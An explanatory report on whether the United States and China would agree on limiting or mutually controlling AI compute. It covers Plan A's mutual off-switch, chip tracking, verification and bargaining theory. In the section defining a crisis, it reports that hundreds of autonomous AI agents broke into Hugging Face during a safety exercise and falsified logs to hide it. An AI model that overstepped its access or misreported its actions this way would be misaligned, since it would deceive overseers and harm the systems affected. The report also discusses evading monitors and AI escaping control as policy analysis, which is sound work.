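# Whether the United States and China Would Negotiate a Compute-Sharing Agreement Before a Crisis

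## What a compute-sharing agreement would be, and what would count as a crisis

A compute-sharing agreement between the United States and China would set how many AI chips each country may have, where they are kept, and who may inspect them or switch them off. No such agreement exists, and no official text uses the term. Advocates of an agreement expect AI companies to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and doubt that anyone could control it if the two countries were racing to build it first.

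One detailed version is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It proposes that Washington and Beijing agree to a "verified slowdown" (Axios, *First look*, 2026) so that superintelligence takes about a decade to arrive instead of a year. The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, so it leaves open whether the two governments would negotiate such an agreement before a crisis or only after one.

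### Compute

Compute means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes it as specialised chips in massive data centres. AI companies need compute both to train models and to run them. In training, engineers run enormous quantities of data through the chips and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Running the trained model to answer users is called inference. A single training run uses far more compute than a single answer, but models give so many answers that inference already took up most of the world's AI compute in 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments might regulate AI through its hardware. The study also reports that AI systems have consistently gained more sophisticated abilities as developers trained them with more compute.

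Companies are short of chips, so they have to choose between training better models and serving their customers. The price of computing power has historically fallen fast, but CNAS (2026) reported that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in May 2026 than in earlier years. Anthropic, a US developer, claims that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that a lack of compute holds them back. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it isn't neutral, but its claim helps explain why a deal about chips would directly affect both countries' ambitions.

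Chips also have a property that the other ingredients of AI lack, which is that someone can count them. A finished model is a file. A thief can copy it and the owner still has it, and much the same goes for training data and for algorithms. Ten thousand chips need a building, a power supply and a great deal of cooling, and while one company is using them nobody else can. Very few firms can make them, too. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out. (A GPU is the commonest kind of AI chip.)

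Chips are still hard to count and locate. Koopmanschap and Barten use a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. A search of public sources, confined to the largest sites, matched only 15% of the chips to particular facilities. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss anything smaller.

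Governments with inspectors and sales records could do much better than outsiders with satellite pictures. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the scenario, gives an estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million is about 300,000 chips. Smuggling makes the remainder harder to account for. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, said that the Chinese government may not know where those chips are either, so it could want a deal, act in good faith, and still be unable to prove that it was complying.

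### Three things that "sharing" could mean

The term "compute-sharing agreement" has no fixed meaning and may refer to quite different deals. None of these deals involves one government lending its chips to the other.

The simplest compute-sharing agreement would be a quota that caps each party's share of the world's chips. In the Plan A scenario, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and everyone else's from 12% to 45%. These figures come from *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group that is broadly sympathetic to the plan. A quota by itself doesn't restrict what owners do with their chips, and it works only if somebody can count them.

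Joint control of the chip supply, with mutual inspection, goes further because it also covers how the chips are used. In the version Astral Codex Ten describes, the two governments tell the few companies that design and manufacture AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and each sends auditors to check that they comply. The governments find chips already in use from sales records and from the size and power consumption of data centres. They move those chips into licensed sites, where the other side's auditors check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Each government can then see roughly what the other is training, but an inspector who sees a forbidden training run can only report it, so stopping the run requires some other mechanism.

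In Plan A, each side puts its compute where the other can disable it. New American chips keep working only while they receive a coded "continue" message from China, and Chinese chips depend on the United States in the same way. Each country also builds new data centres in third countries, American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that its rival could disable them without striking its home territory. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). Unlike mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which is deterrence by the threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects, MACD requires an agreement between the two sides.

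Plan A combines all three, but a government could accept one and refuse another. Someone who read a headline about a deal "to share compute" would not know which one the two sides had signed.

### Five levels of agreement

It helps to put these ideas on one scale with the much more modest things that the two governments already discuss:

1. Talks: officials meet and exchange views on the risks of AI.
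2. Incident warnings: each side alerts the other to a serious AI accident or attack.
3. Exchange of safety practice: the two compare how they test advanced models.
4. Verified limits on compute: each side accepts a ceiling on its chips or its training runs and lets the other check.
5. Mutual power to disable compute: each side can shut down the other's AI chips if the deal breaks.

By November 2026 the two governments were working on more limited forms of cooperation than compute sharing. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that they had begun a dialogue, were setting up a direct channel for warnings about incidents, and expected to exchange practices for testing models before release. None of the measures he described would limit either country's chips.

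A compute-sharing agreement would fall at level 4 or 5. The step from level 3 to level 4 is by far the largest on the lower part of the scale. Up to level 3, a government chooses what information to hand over and can stop at any time. At level 4, it accepts a limit on an industry it regards as strategic and allows foreigners to inspect that industry.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty that shows what such limits might look like. The institute regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban any new training run that takes more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations in total (a one followed by 24 zeros) and would require approval and monitoring for any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.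 By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could train another model on that scale under the treaty. The researchers deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run has to be before it produces something dangerous.

Some of the tools for checking such limits may be developed for other reasons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers how to enforce US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips, chiefly to China. It classes data-centre visits as established but invasive. In a newer technique that needs no visit, trusted servers send a signal to the chip and use the delay before its response to calculate the farthest away it could be. The paper suggests that methods proven in export enforcement could later support an international agreement on AI. If so, some of the tools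 needed for level 4 could exist before either government had decided to seek it.

### Negotiation, crisis and force

Two governments are negotiating when officials with authority to speak for them work on a text that would commit both sides. Talks without such a text are a dialogue, and that is what the two governments announced in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council, which both describe a forum to "exchange views on risks and benefits". If a working group inside that dialogue began to trade drafts of a limit on chips, it would be negotiating, whatever its members called it.

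A crisis is an event that both governments see as a grave and urgent threat and that forces their leaders to decide within days or weeks. In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The break-in was alarming and may well have made it easier for the two governments to agree on an incident channel, which they announced in late September. But it was not a crisis by this definition, because neither president had to make an urgent decision in the months between. An accident that frightened Washington but not Beijing would not qualify either. A crisis need not start with AI. A war scare over Taiwan would qualify, though it seems unlikely to make either side more willing to admit the other's inspectors.

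"Forced" also needs defining, because no treaty on compute could work without the consent of both governments. A crisis forces an agreement if the two governments would have refused the same terms shortly before it and accept them because of it. An agreement can be voluntary without being friendly, as when a government signs because it fears losing the race, provided that the timing was not driven by an emergency.

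A shock can start talks between two parties or close a deal they are already discussing, and one party can also put pressure on the other deliberately. Suppose two neighbours share a private road. In the first case, a storm washes part of it away, and they talk for the first time about who should pay for drains. In the second, they have had a draft agreement for a year but are stuck on how to split the bill, until an ambulance sinks into the mud and they sign the same weekend. In the third, one neighbour parks his tractor across the road until the other pays.

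If an AI system escaped its developers' control, the United States and China could be prompted to start talks or, if they already had a draft, to conclude them. Deliberate pressure, such as tighter export controls or a threat of sabotage, would be a crisis only if the other side had to respond within days or weeks. These cases are easy to confuse in a search for precedents. If two governments discussed a treaty for years and signed it after a scare, that is poor evidence that a scare can produce a treaty without earlier talks.

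The order of events matters mainly because the technology for an agreement takes longer to prepare than a crisis allows. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A is one to two years from being ready, while a crisis by definition allows days or weeks. Level 5 would take longer still, since it requires designing chips that a rival's codes can control and building data centres abroad to house them. Leaders in a hurry could take the much cruder step of cutting power to the large data centres they know about. Kokotajlo says that in the hundred or so war games his team has run, the players representing the two countries fairly often, though not in most games, agree to unplug their data centres, usually after a superintelligent AI has already gone rogue and usually too late. These are role-playing exercises run by people who favour a deal, so they are weak evidence of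 what real governments would do. But the timing problem does not depend on them. If both governments become frightened enough to negotiate only once control of AI is lost, talks will begin after the disaster that the agreement should have prevented. Scher and colleagues also expect verification to become harder with delay, as chips spread and more suppliers learn to make them, and they conclude that the measures must be ready before leaders want them. A crisis could therefore help if it were bad enough to move both governments but mild enough to leave them in charge, and if it came after a draft agreement and some working equipment were ready.

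## How a compute deterrence regime would work and why it needs consent

Under Plan A, the United States and China would forbid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. But they would keep building data centres during the slowdown and let the world's stock of chips grow. A government that broke the agreement in 2035 would therefore start its dash for superintelligence with far more compute than anyone has now. MACD is meant to deal with that danger.

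### Why the plan needs an off switch

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique, compares the extra chips to dry tinder piled inside a city that has just stopped a fire at its gates. His arithmetic uses the AI Futures Project's own estimates that the world's compute will grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

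A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, each of which makes an explosion five times faster, so an explosion that began in 2033 would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one in 2030. By 2040 there would have been four steps, making an explosion 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would last a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

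Those figures cover the whole world's compute, and one country would have only its share. But with 35% of the 2040 stock, the United States would still have over 4,000 times the compute it had before the deal. By the same rule, its explosion would run about 350 times faster, so what would have taken a year would take about a day.

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the fivefold rule is only a modelling estimate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo uses a milder illustration, in which a country that was a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033. One reader of the Forethought post on the forum LessWrong objects that research needs more than compute, since extra chips don't shorten an experiment that takes a week to give a result. This seems a good objection to the one-day figure, which would require the AI systems to avoid nearly every such delay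 at once. It weakens the case for a switch less, because a month would already be alarmingly short.

Algorithms, like chips, could fuel a fast intelligence explosion. Companies in Plan A must publish their new algorithms, and the Consortium, the body through which the governments run the agreement, decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a government breaking the deal could start using all the banned ones at once. More countries and companies would also become able to start a fast explosion as the 2030s went on, and each would have to wonder whether another was about to do so.

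How much this matters depends on what one expects to happen without a deal. Davidson grants that if an ordinary race is 99% likely to end in human extinction, speeding it up a hundredfold can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, a plan that accumulates compute and later collapses could cause what it was meant to prevent.

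### How each side would get hold of the switch

The first step is joint control of new chips. Astral Codex Ten calls this part easy because the firms that can design or make advanced AI chips are all in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on one of them.

Next the governments locate the existing chips, finding 98.5% of them by the plan's estimate. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the AI Futures Project, quotes a supplement on covert projects that estimates how much compute China could divert if it began a competent effort a year before the deal and the United States carried out its part competently. The estimate is between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence, and the median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. The estimate doesn't account for the chance that somebody discovers the project later.

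A hidden stock of that size would be a serious research cluster. The argument for tolerating it is that the legal projects would have perhaps a hundred times as much compute. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should also think that today's giant data centres could do it in a few months, and should be more frightened of having no deal. He's right that the first belief implies the second, but if small clusters are that capable, this kind of agreement would also be much harder to keep.

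The chips that the governments find then go to the licensed, monitored sites. Cost is unlikely to stop the plan. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and monitoring would then add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Kokotajlo says that MACD covers only data centres built after the deal, because its purpose is to put both countries back where they were before it. On the day of signing, there is therefore nothing to destroy, and the deal relies only on inspection. Under the plan, compute grows about fivefold a year at first. If all of that growth went into new sites, four fifths of the world's compute would be under the switch after one year and about 96% after two.

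Kokotajlo recommends combining two ways to disable the new data centres. The "continue" messages are bloodless but complicated, and a suspicious general might wonder whether the other side had found a flaw in them. Putting the buildings in a third country is cruder but much harder to cheat. Each country's newest data centres would be next door to its rival, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, the rival could seize them, though Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands. The owner would lose the chips in either case. He contrasts this with China having to fire missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington.

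The host countries would also have to agree. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi quotes a sceptic, Kyle Corbitt, who can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there on the ground that Canada is a soft target for the United States. thezvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan, provided the money is good. Kokotajlo would pick another country if Canada refused. He thinks a country like Mongolia, with no AI industry of its own, might welcome the leverage, since a host could also seize or destroy the data centres on its soil. That may well make the hosts keener, but it also gives two more governments a say in whether the switch works.

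### Noticing a breach and stopping it in time

Davidson has three doubts about MACD, two of them about speed. If detection takes several days, the rival would catch a forbidden two-week intelligence explosion halfway through, but would learn of a one-day explosion only after it ended. Destroying the data centres halfway through would not undo everything, because a government that had copied out its new models and methods would begin the next race ahead. Forethought also expects very reliable detection to be difficult when the other party is a state with millions of expert-level AI systems. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards against helping to defeat the monitoring.

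Kokotajlo replies that under Plan A, research data centres would publish live logs of their activity for anyone to read, including rival companies, university scientists and foreign governments. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. He contrasts the public logs with monthly visits by auditors, which would leave a reckless company unwatched in between. Auditors might also fail to recognise a dangerous experiment that managers described as safety research. A competitor would probably recognise it, and would have a commercial reason to complain.

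This explains who would notice a violation better than it explains how soon a government would be sure of one. Readers might spot a strange training run within the hour, and the two governments might then argue for a month about whether it broke the rules. Kokotajlo accepts that cases will be ambiguous. He says his greatest worry about the whole plan is that regulators will examine something dangerous and approve it.

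Destroying the compute quickly enough is a separate problem. How soon a chip stops working after the coded messages stop depends on how often it needs one. A chip that needs a message once a day can run for up to a day without one, which is fast enough for the two-week explosion of 2033 but too slow for one that takes half a day. Hourly messages would stop chips sooner, but a broken cable could then shut down a large part of a country's economy within hours, and the country might not believe that the cable was the cause.

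Seizing buildings takes longer than withholding a code, and a government that planned a breach would presumably plan to defend the buildings. Davidson proposes keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres and from the area around the host country. The United States would then be putting its most valuable industrial sites next to China and promising not to defend them. The plan requires something like this, because a data centre that its owner could protect would no longer be subject to the switch.

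### Whether anyone would use it

Davidson's biggest doubt is whether a government that detected a breach and could respond would choose to do so. Nuclear deterrence works because the United States knows that if it fired at Russia, Russia would fire back. That fear of retaliation prevents the first strike, which is what everyone wants. In MACD, however, the first strike is the punishment for breaking the agreement. If the United States broke it and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy the Chinese ones. Fear of retaliation therefore discourages China from enforcing the deal.

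China would have a further reason to hesitate. Besides the data centres under the switch, each country in Plan A keeps some compute in reserve, where its rival can't reach it. Forethought gives the shares for both:

| | United States | China | Everyone else | US compute for each unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned split in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% | 1.75 |
| Reserves out of reach | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 |

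The reserves have the same proportions as the world's compute before the deal. While the agreement holds, the United States has 35 units for every 20 in China, a little under two to one. After both sides have used the switch, only the reserves are left, and the ratio is 80 to 8. Punishing an American breach would therefore leave China with five or six times less compute relative to the United States. Davidson concludes that using the switch would probably lower China's chance of winning the race that followed.

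By contrast, if China broke the deal and the United States used the switch, the American lead would grow from less than two to one to ten to one. Both countries would suffer terrible economic damage, but the United States would come out further ahead. The American threat is therefore easier to believe than the Chinese one, and a regime with two equal-looking switches would deter China more than it deterred the United States. Chinese negotiators can work this out too, and they might ask for larger reserves before signing. The United States would then have to accept that a collapse of the deal no longer restored its lead.

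China would care about the length of the race as well as the ratio. If the reserves are about as large as each country's stock before the deal, destruction would turn a race that lasts a day into one that lasts something like a year. China would be much further behind, but it would have months to bargain, threaten or catch up. It might prefer that if it were sure it would otherwise lose within a day, but it might not if it thought the American project would probably turn out harmless.

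Kokotajlo agrees with much of this. He wants the switch to be ruinous for the government that uses it, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's compute over tariffs. He gives the example of a company that develops a new way for AI systems to learn on the job, which makes them much more capable and breaks the existing safety techniques. If that alarmed the other government only moderately, it would protest, impose tariffs, or exclude the company's country from the next Olympics. It would destroy the compute only to prevent something it feared more than losing its own.

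Kokotajlo also concedes that the threat might fail. In his scenario, the deal has held for several years when a pro-AI president takes office and American companies say they can now see a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are uneasy but not terrified. They may be "too chicken to blow up the data centres", in which case the United States goes ahead despite the threat and everyone hopes for the best. He still prefers this to the world as it is, because the deal would already have allowed years of research and public scrutiny. That argument works only if the years of preparation are worth more than the speed the extra chips add, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

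Using the switch would also do more damage every year. Forethought argues that destroying data centres alone wouldn't be enough, because a country that kept its chip factories could soon rebuild them, and one that kept its robots could soon rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore confines factories and robots to special zones that the rival can destroy. On Davidson's reading, carrying out the threat by the later 2030s would mean wrecking most of the physical economy. He sees Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls as a small early sign of the pressure that any president considering it would face.

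One fix Davidson suggests is to have very reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat believable, but it would also let AI systems make an irreversible military decision under an agreement based on the premise that nobody yet knows how far to trust them. A false alarm would be catastrophic, and the country under attack could not ask a person to call off the strike.

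The plan also has a simpler, procedural gap. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that the plan provides no way to settle disputes before someone uses the switch, and asks whether it amounts to a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo describes governments that "yell at each other" and bargain, which sounds like ordinary diplomacy, as he intends. But arms control agreements usually create a commission where officials can argue about a suspicious site for months. If an intelligence explosion lasts two weeks, a commission needs rules about what stops while it deliberates. Negotiators could require each country to suspend any disputed training run until both sides had examined it, which would probably do more for stability than a faster switch.

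Davidson would prefer that the governments stop building data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, nobody would have a large stock of new chips, and building one would take time. He also argues that starting this way keeps more options open, since a government can add data centres later but will be reluctant to destroy those it has. Kokotajlo calls the idea very reasonable and says he would be happy with it. *Additional research for Plan A*, published the day after the scenario, describes a version of the plan that limits compute as more enforceable than the original.

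The AI Futures Project still leans towards more chips, for reasons that have little to do with deterrence. Unlike an algorithm, a data centre can be destroyed once it exists. Kokotajlo suspects that most of the risk comes from new kinds of AI rather than more of the present kind. Safe methods may also need more compute. Many current systems write out their reasoning in words that people can read, and a more efficient design might not. A developer with ten times the chips could keep using the readable design. So the choice between the two versions depends largely on whether one trusts the switch. If one doesn't, the case for accumulating chips is much weaker, and so is the case for needing level 5. A level 4 agreement that capped new compute would leave far less of it to destroy.

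### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced MAIM, in which states deter any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI by threatening to sabotage it. The sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack to a strike on a data centre. MAIM needs no treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues model the idea on nuclear mutual assured destruction and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

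thezvi lists MACD as a version of MAIM. As a description of the threat that is fair, since in both cases a government that fears its rival's AI project can put an end to it. The two differ in where the power to do so comes from. In MAIM a state relies on its own hackers, spies and missiles, and the target has no say. In MACD the target supplies the power itself. It builds its data centres within the rival's reach, fits them with chips that obey the rival's codes, and publishes what happens inside.

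MACD deters both countries only if both adopt it. If Washington wanted it and Beijing didn't, the United States could still move its new data centres to Mongolia and hand China the codes, but it would give China a veto over American AI and receive nothing in return. It could not make chips designed and manufactured in China wait for a message from Washington, or make Chinese companies build their data centres in Canada. Each country will therefore want to see the other adopt MACD at the same pace.

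Both countries would also have to keep consenting. Either could later start making chips that ignored the messages, and the other would need inspectors in the factories to detect this. A crisis can frighten a government into signing, but it can't ensure a decade of cooperation with foreign auditors. That cooperation would have to survive several elections in the United States and perhaps a change of leader in China.

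MAIM has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It could begin tomorrow without negotiations, but each side would have to guess what the other is building. An attack would probably hit the other country's home territory, the kind of escalation that the sites in Mongolia and Canada are meant to avoid. MAIM also shares Davidson's third problem, because a government that sabotages its rival's data centres has to expect the same in return.

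The threat of sabotage could affect the negotiations. A government that already believes its rival could cripple its data centres gives up comparatively little by agreeing to MACD, and gains some warning and some rules. It gives up a great deal if it believes its data centres are safe, so each country has less reason to consent as it gets better at defending them.

### Other ways to share control

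The treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 would hold AI development back from the start. Because it sets low ceilings on training runs, a country that broke it would advance more slowly than under Plan A. The treaty would depend far more on inspection than on mutual destruction. Its drafters acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments might abuse their enforcement powers. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing is worse.

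Supporters of Plan A and supporters of a shutdown are closer than their plans suggest. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a team member wrote that a full shutdown is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A. According to thezvi, the team does not recommend a shutdown mainly because it expects one to be unstable and hard to get governments to accept. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down. A hidden cluster would matter more under a shutdown, because no legal project would be extending its lead over it.

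Another possibility is to give several sovereign states the power to shut down compute. Plan A starts with two countries and would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip industry. Each would regulate its own companies while the others watched. Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, quoted by thezvi, describes the result as a world in which any one of two to five powers could bring on a global "compute winter". He prefers that to a system in which a few powers can cut off anyone they dislike and exempt themselves.

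If more parties controlled the switch, it would be more likely that one of them used it, which helps with Davidson's third problem but also increases the danger of a mistake. The location of data centres becomes a harder problem too. Forethought imagines that Europe has caught up and put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop a European breach by itself. It would have to rely on China to destroy the rest, and China and Europe might be acting together.

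A joint US-China laboratory would go further than inspection, since the two countries would do the most dangerous research together. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes a partial version, in which Chinese officials and researchers would be permanently present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, while the work was kept secret from everyone else. Another reader objects that if the shared researchers discovered a method that needed few chips, both governments would know it and each could run it in secret. The deal would then survive only if each government feared the technology enough to abstain even when nobody was looking. That is much harder to achieve than an agreement to stop as long as the other side can be seen to stop. Joint research makes it easier to see what the other side knows, but it can't replace control of the chips.

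### How long the equipment would take

All of these designs except a bare quota need equipment that can show what a data centre is doing without revealing everything inside it. The one-to-two-year estimate in Astral Codex Ten comes from a writer who has recommended grants to organisations developing this equipment, so he knows the work and may be inclined to optimism about it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is a useful check because it deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. It finds that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and that verifying rules on how data centres develop and run AI appears possible "within a few years" if governments make a serious effort. One such scheme would require someone to design a new, narrow-purpose device, manufacture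 it in quantity and install it in each data centre. This timeline is compatible with the estimate of one to two years if the shorter estimate covers only getting the technology working and the longer one also covers installation. Neither includes the time needed to negotiate an agreement or build the first data centre in Mongolia.

The AI Futures Project would like the deal to begin at least a year before AI systems can do all the coding in AI research, because secret projects become much more dangerous after that. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If coding is automated before the rest, the deal would have to start by the end of 2027, and work on the equipment would have to start between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. On this timeline, the equipment work should already be under way, before either government has asked for it. Many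 forecasters expect this automation much later, which would leave time to spare.

Companies and research groups can build and test monitoring devices without a treaty, and either government could fund the work without conceding anything to the other. But neither country has any reason to build the switch until the other has agreed to do the same.

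## What each government would gain and give up

Each government will sign only if it expects the agreement to leave it better off than a race would. Under Plan A, the United States would let China's share of the world's compute more than double, and would publish the algorithms that help keep American companies ahead. In return, it would see the Chinese projects it fears slow down, and would have years to learn how to control superintelligence before anyone built it. China would gain algorithms, chips and time to catch up, but would have to open its data centres to American auditors and accept foreign limits on an industry it wants to control itself.

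### Why rivals who would both gain can fail to agree

In the standard account of this problem, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when they could agree to the same outcome without fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can go to war instead. War would cost each state $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range. It exists because a war would waste $40 that the states could have shared.

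A race to superintelligence is similarly wasteful if it might end in catastrophe for both countries, so there should be some agreement that both prefer to racing. Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach it.

One is private information. If each state is certain that it would win, war looks worth $80 to both, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. Talking could correct the mistake, but each state has a reason to exaggerate its strength and may need to hide the proof. In 1904 Russia's leaders wouldn't compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because they were almost sure they would win a war. The Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't have convinced the Russians without explaining how it planned to fight, which would have made winning harder. American officials would have the same difficulty if their country's lead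 came from a secret training method, since proving it to Beijing would mean revealing the method.

The other reason is that governments can't always commit to keeping an agreement. No court can enforce it, so each has to ask whether the other will still want to keep it next year. This is especially hard when they are bargaining over a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more. Compute is also a source of power, so if the United States conceded chips this year, China would be in a stronger position in the next negotiation.

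Superintelligence may also look like an indivisible prize, because whoever gets it first might dominate everyone else. Fearon doubts that many disputes are indivisible, since governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems. That seems right for AI, because the winner could promise to share the benefits, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had superintelligence. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons for war to an AI race and considers the commitment problem the more dangerous of the two.

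### A worked example

Some invented numbers can illustrate how fear of a catastrophe might change each government's choice. Suppose that, for each government, winning the race is worth 100, losing is worth 0, a catastrophe is worth −100, and a verified deal is worth 45. Both governments believe the United States would win with probability 0.7 and China with probability 0.3. Let q be a government's estimate of the probability that racing ends in catastrophe.

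Racing is then worth (1 − q) × 70 − 100q = 70 − 170q to the United States, and (1 − q) × 30 − 100q = 30 − 130q to China. China prefers the deal even if it sees no danger, because the deal is worth 45 to it and racing is worth at most 30. The United States prefers the deal only if q exceeds 25/170, or about 15%.

The deal might well be worth less than 45, since inspections are costly and each government would worry that the other was cheating. If it is worth only 25, the United States would need to see a danger of about 26% (45/170) to accept it. China would now also need to see some danger, but only about 4% (5/130).

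A crisis could therefore bring about an agreement by raising q. If Washington put q at 10% before a serious accident and at 30% afterwards, it would refuse both versions of the deal before the accident and accept either one after it. But an accident could also make a deal look worse. Suppose that q rises from 10% to 20%, and that Washington also learns of a hidden Chinese project and lowers its value for the deal from 45 to 25. The value of racing falls from 53 to 36, so Washington still refuses, even though it sees more danger than before.

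Changing one assumption at a time moves the thresholds substantially. The table gives the lowest q at which each government would accept.

| Assumption | Deal worth 45: US | Deal worth 45: China | Deal worth 25: US | Deal worth 25: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 15% | any | 26% | 4% |
| Even race (each expects 0.5) | 3% | 3% | 17% | 17% |
| China expects to win with 0.6, US with 0.7 | 15% | 9% | 26% | 22% |
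| Losing is worth −50 | 6% | any | 19% | any |
| Catastrophe is worth −1,000 | 2% | any | 4% | 0.5% |
| Deal removes only half the danger | 26% | any | 42% | 7% |

A government that regards catastrophe as ten times worse would find the better deal appealing once it put the risk at just 2%. Two officials who agree about the odds could therefore disagree about the deal. The last row is more discouraging, because governments would be much more reluctant to accept a deal that only halves the danger, and nobody can promise that a slowdown would remove it.

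The United States is harder to persuade than China in every row except the even race. This assumes that the deal is worth the same to both, which is probably the weakest assumption in the example. If the Chinese leadership thought foreign inspectors threatened its hold on power and valued the deal at only 10, it too would need to see a 15% danger.

The governments could also divide the gains unequally. Racing is worth 100 − 300q to the two of them together, and the better deal is worth 90. If they could split the 90 however they liked, some split would leave both better off than racing once q passed about 3%. At a q of 10%, for example, racing is worth 53 to the United States and 17 to China. The United States would refuse an equal split, which gives it 45, but both would gain from a deal worth 60 to the United States and 30 to China. The United States might receive the extra 15 as a larger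 quota of chips, bigger reserves outside China's reach, or a concession on trade. The weaker deal is worth 50 in total, so q would have to pass about 17% before any split left both better off.

So better terms can give the leading country some of the motivation to agree that a crisis would. Those terms may be hard to find because each government will want the acceptable deal that most favors it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces this tension between sharing gains and seeking the best terms to the strategist Thomas Schelling. A government that expects its rival to be more frightened next year has a reason to wait.

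### Inspections that reveal too much

The value of the deal depends heavily on what inspectors would see. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why rivals buy expensive weapons when they could agree on the same balance of power without them, a puzzle similar to Fearon's. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the lack of agreements, by letting inspectors look everywhere. States often refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that would help their own side in a war. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to catch cheating but not so much that it makes the inspected state unsafe, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

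After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but proving it meant admitting inspectors to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials concluded that he had weapons to hide.

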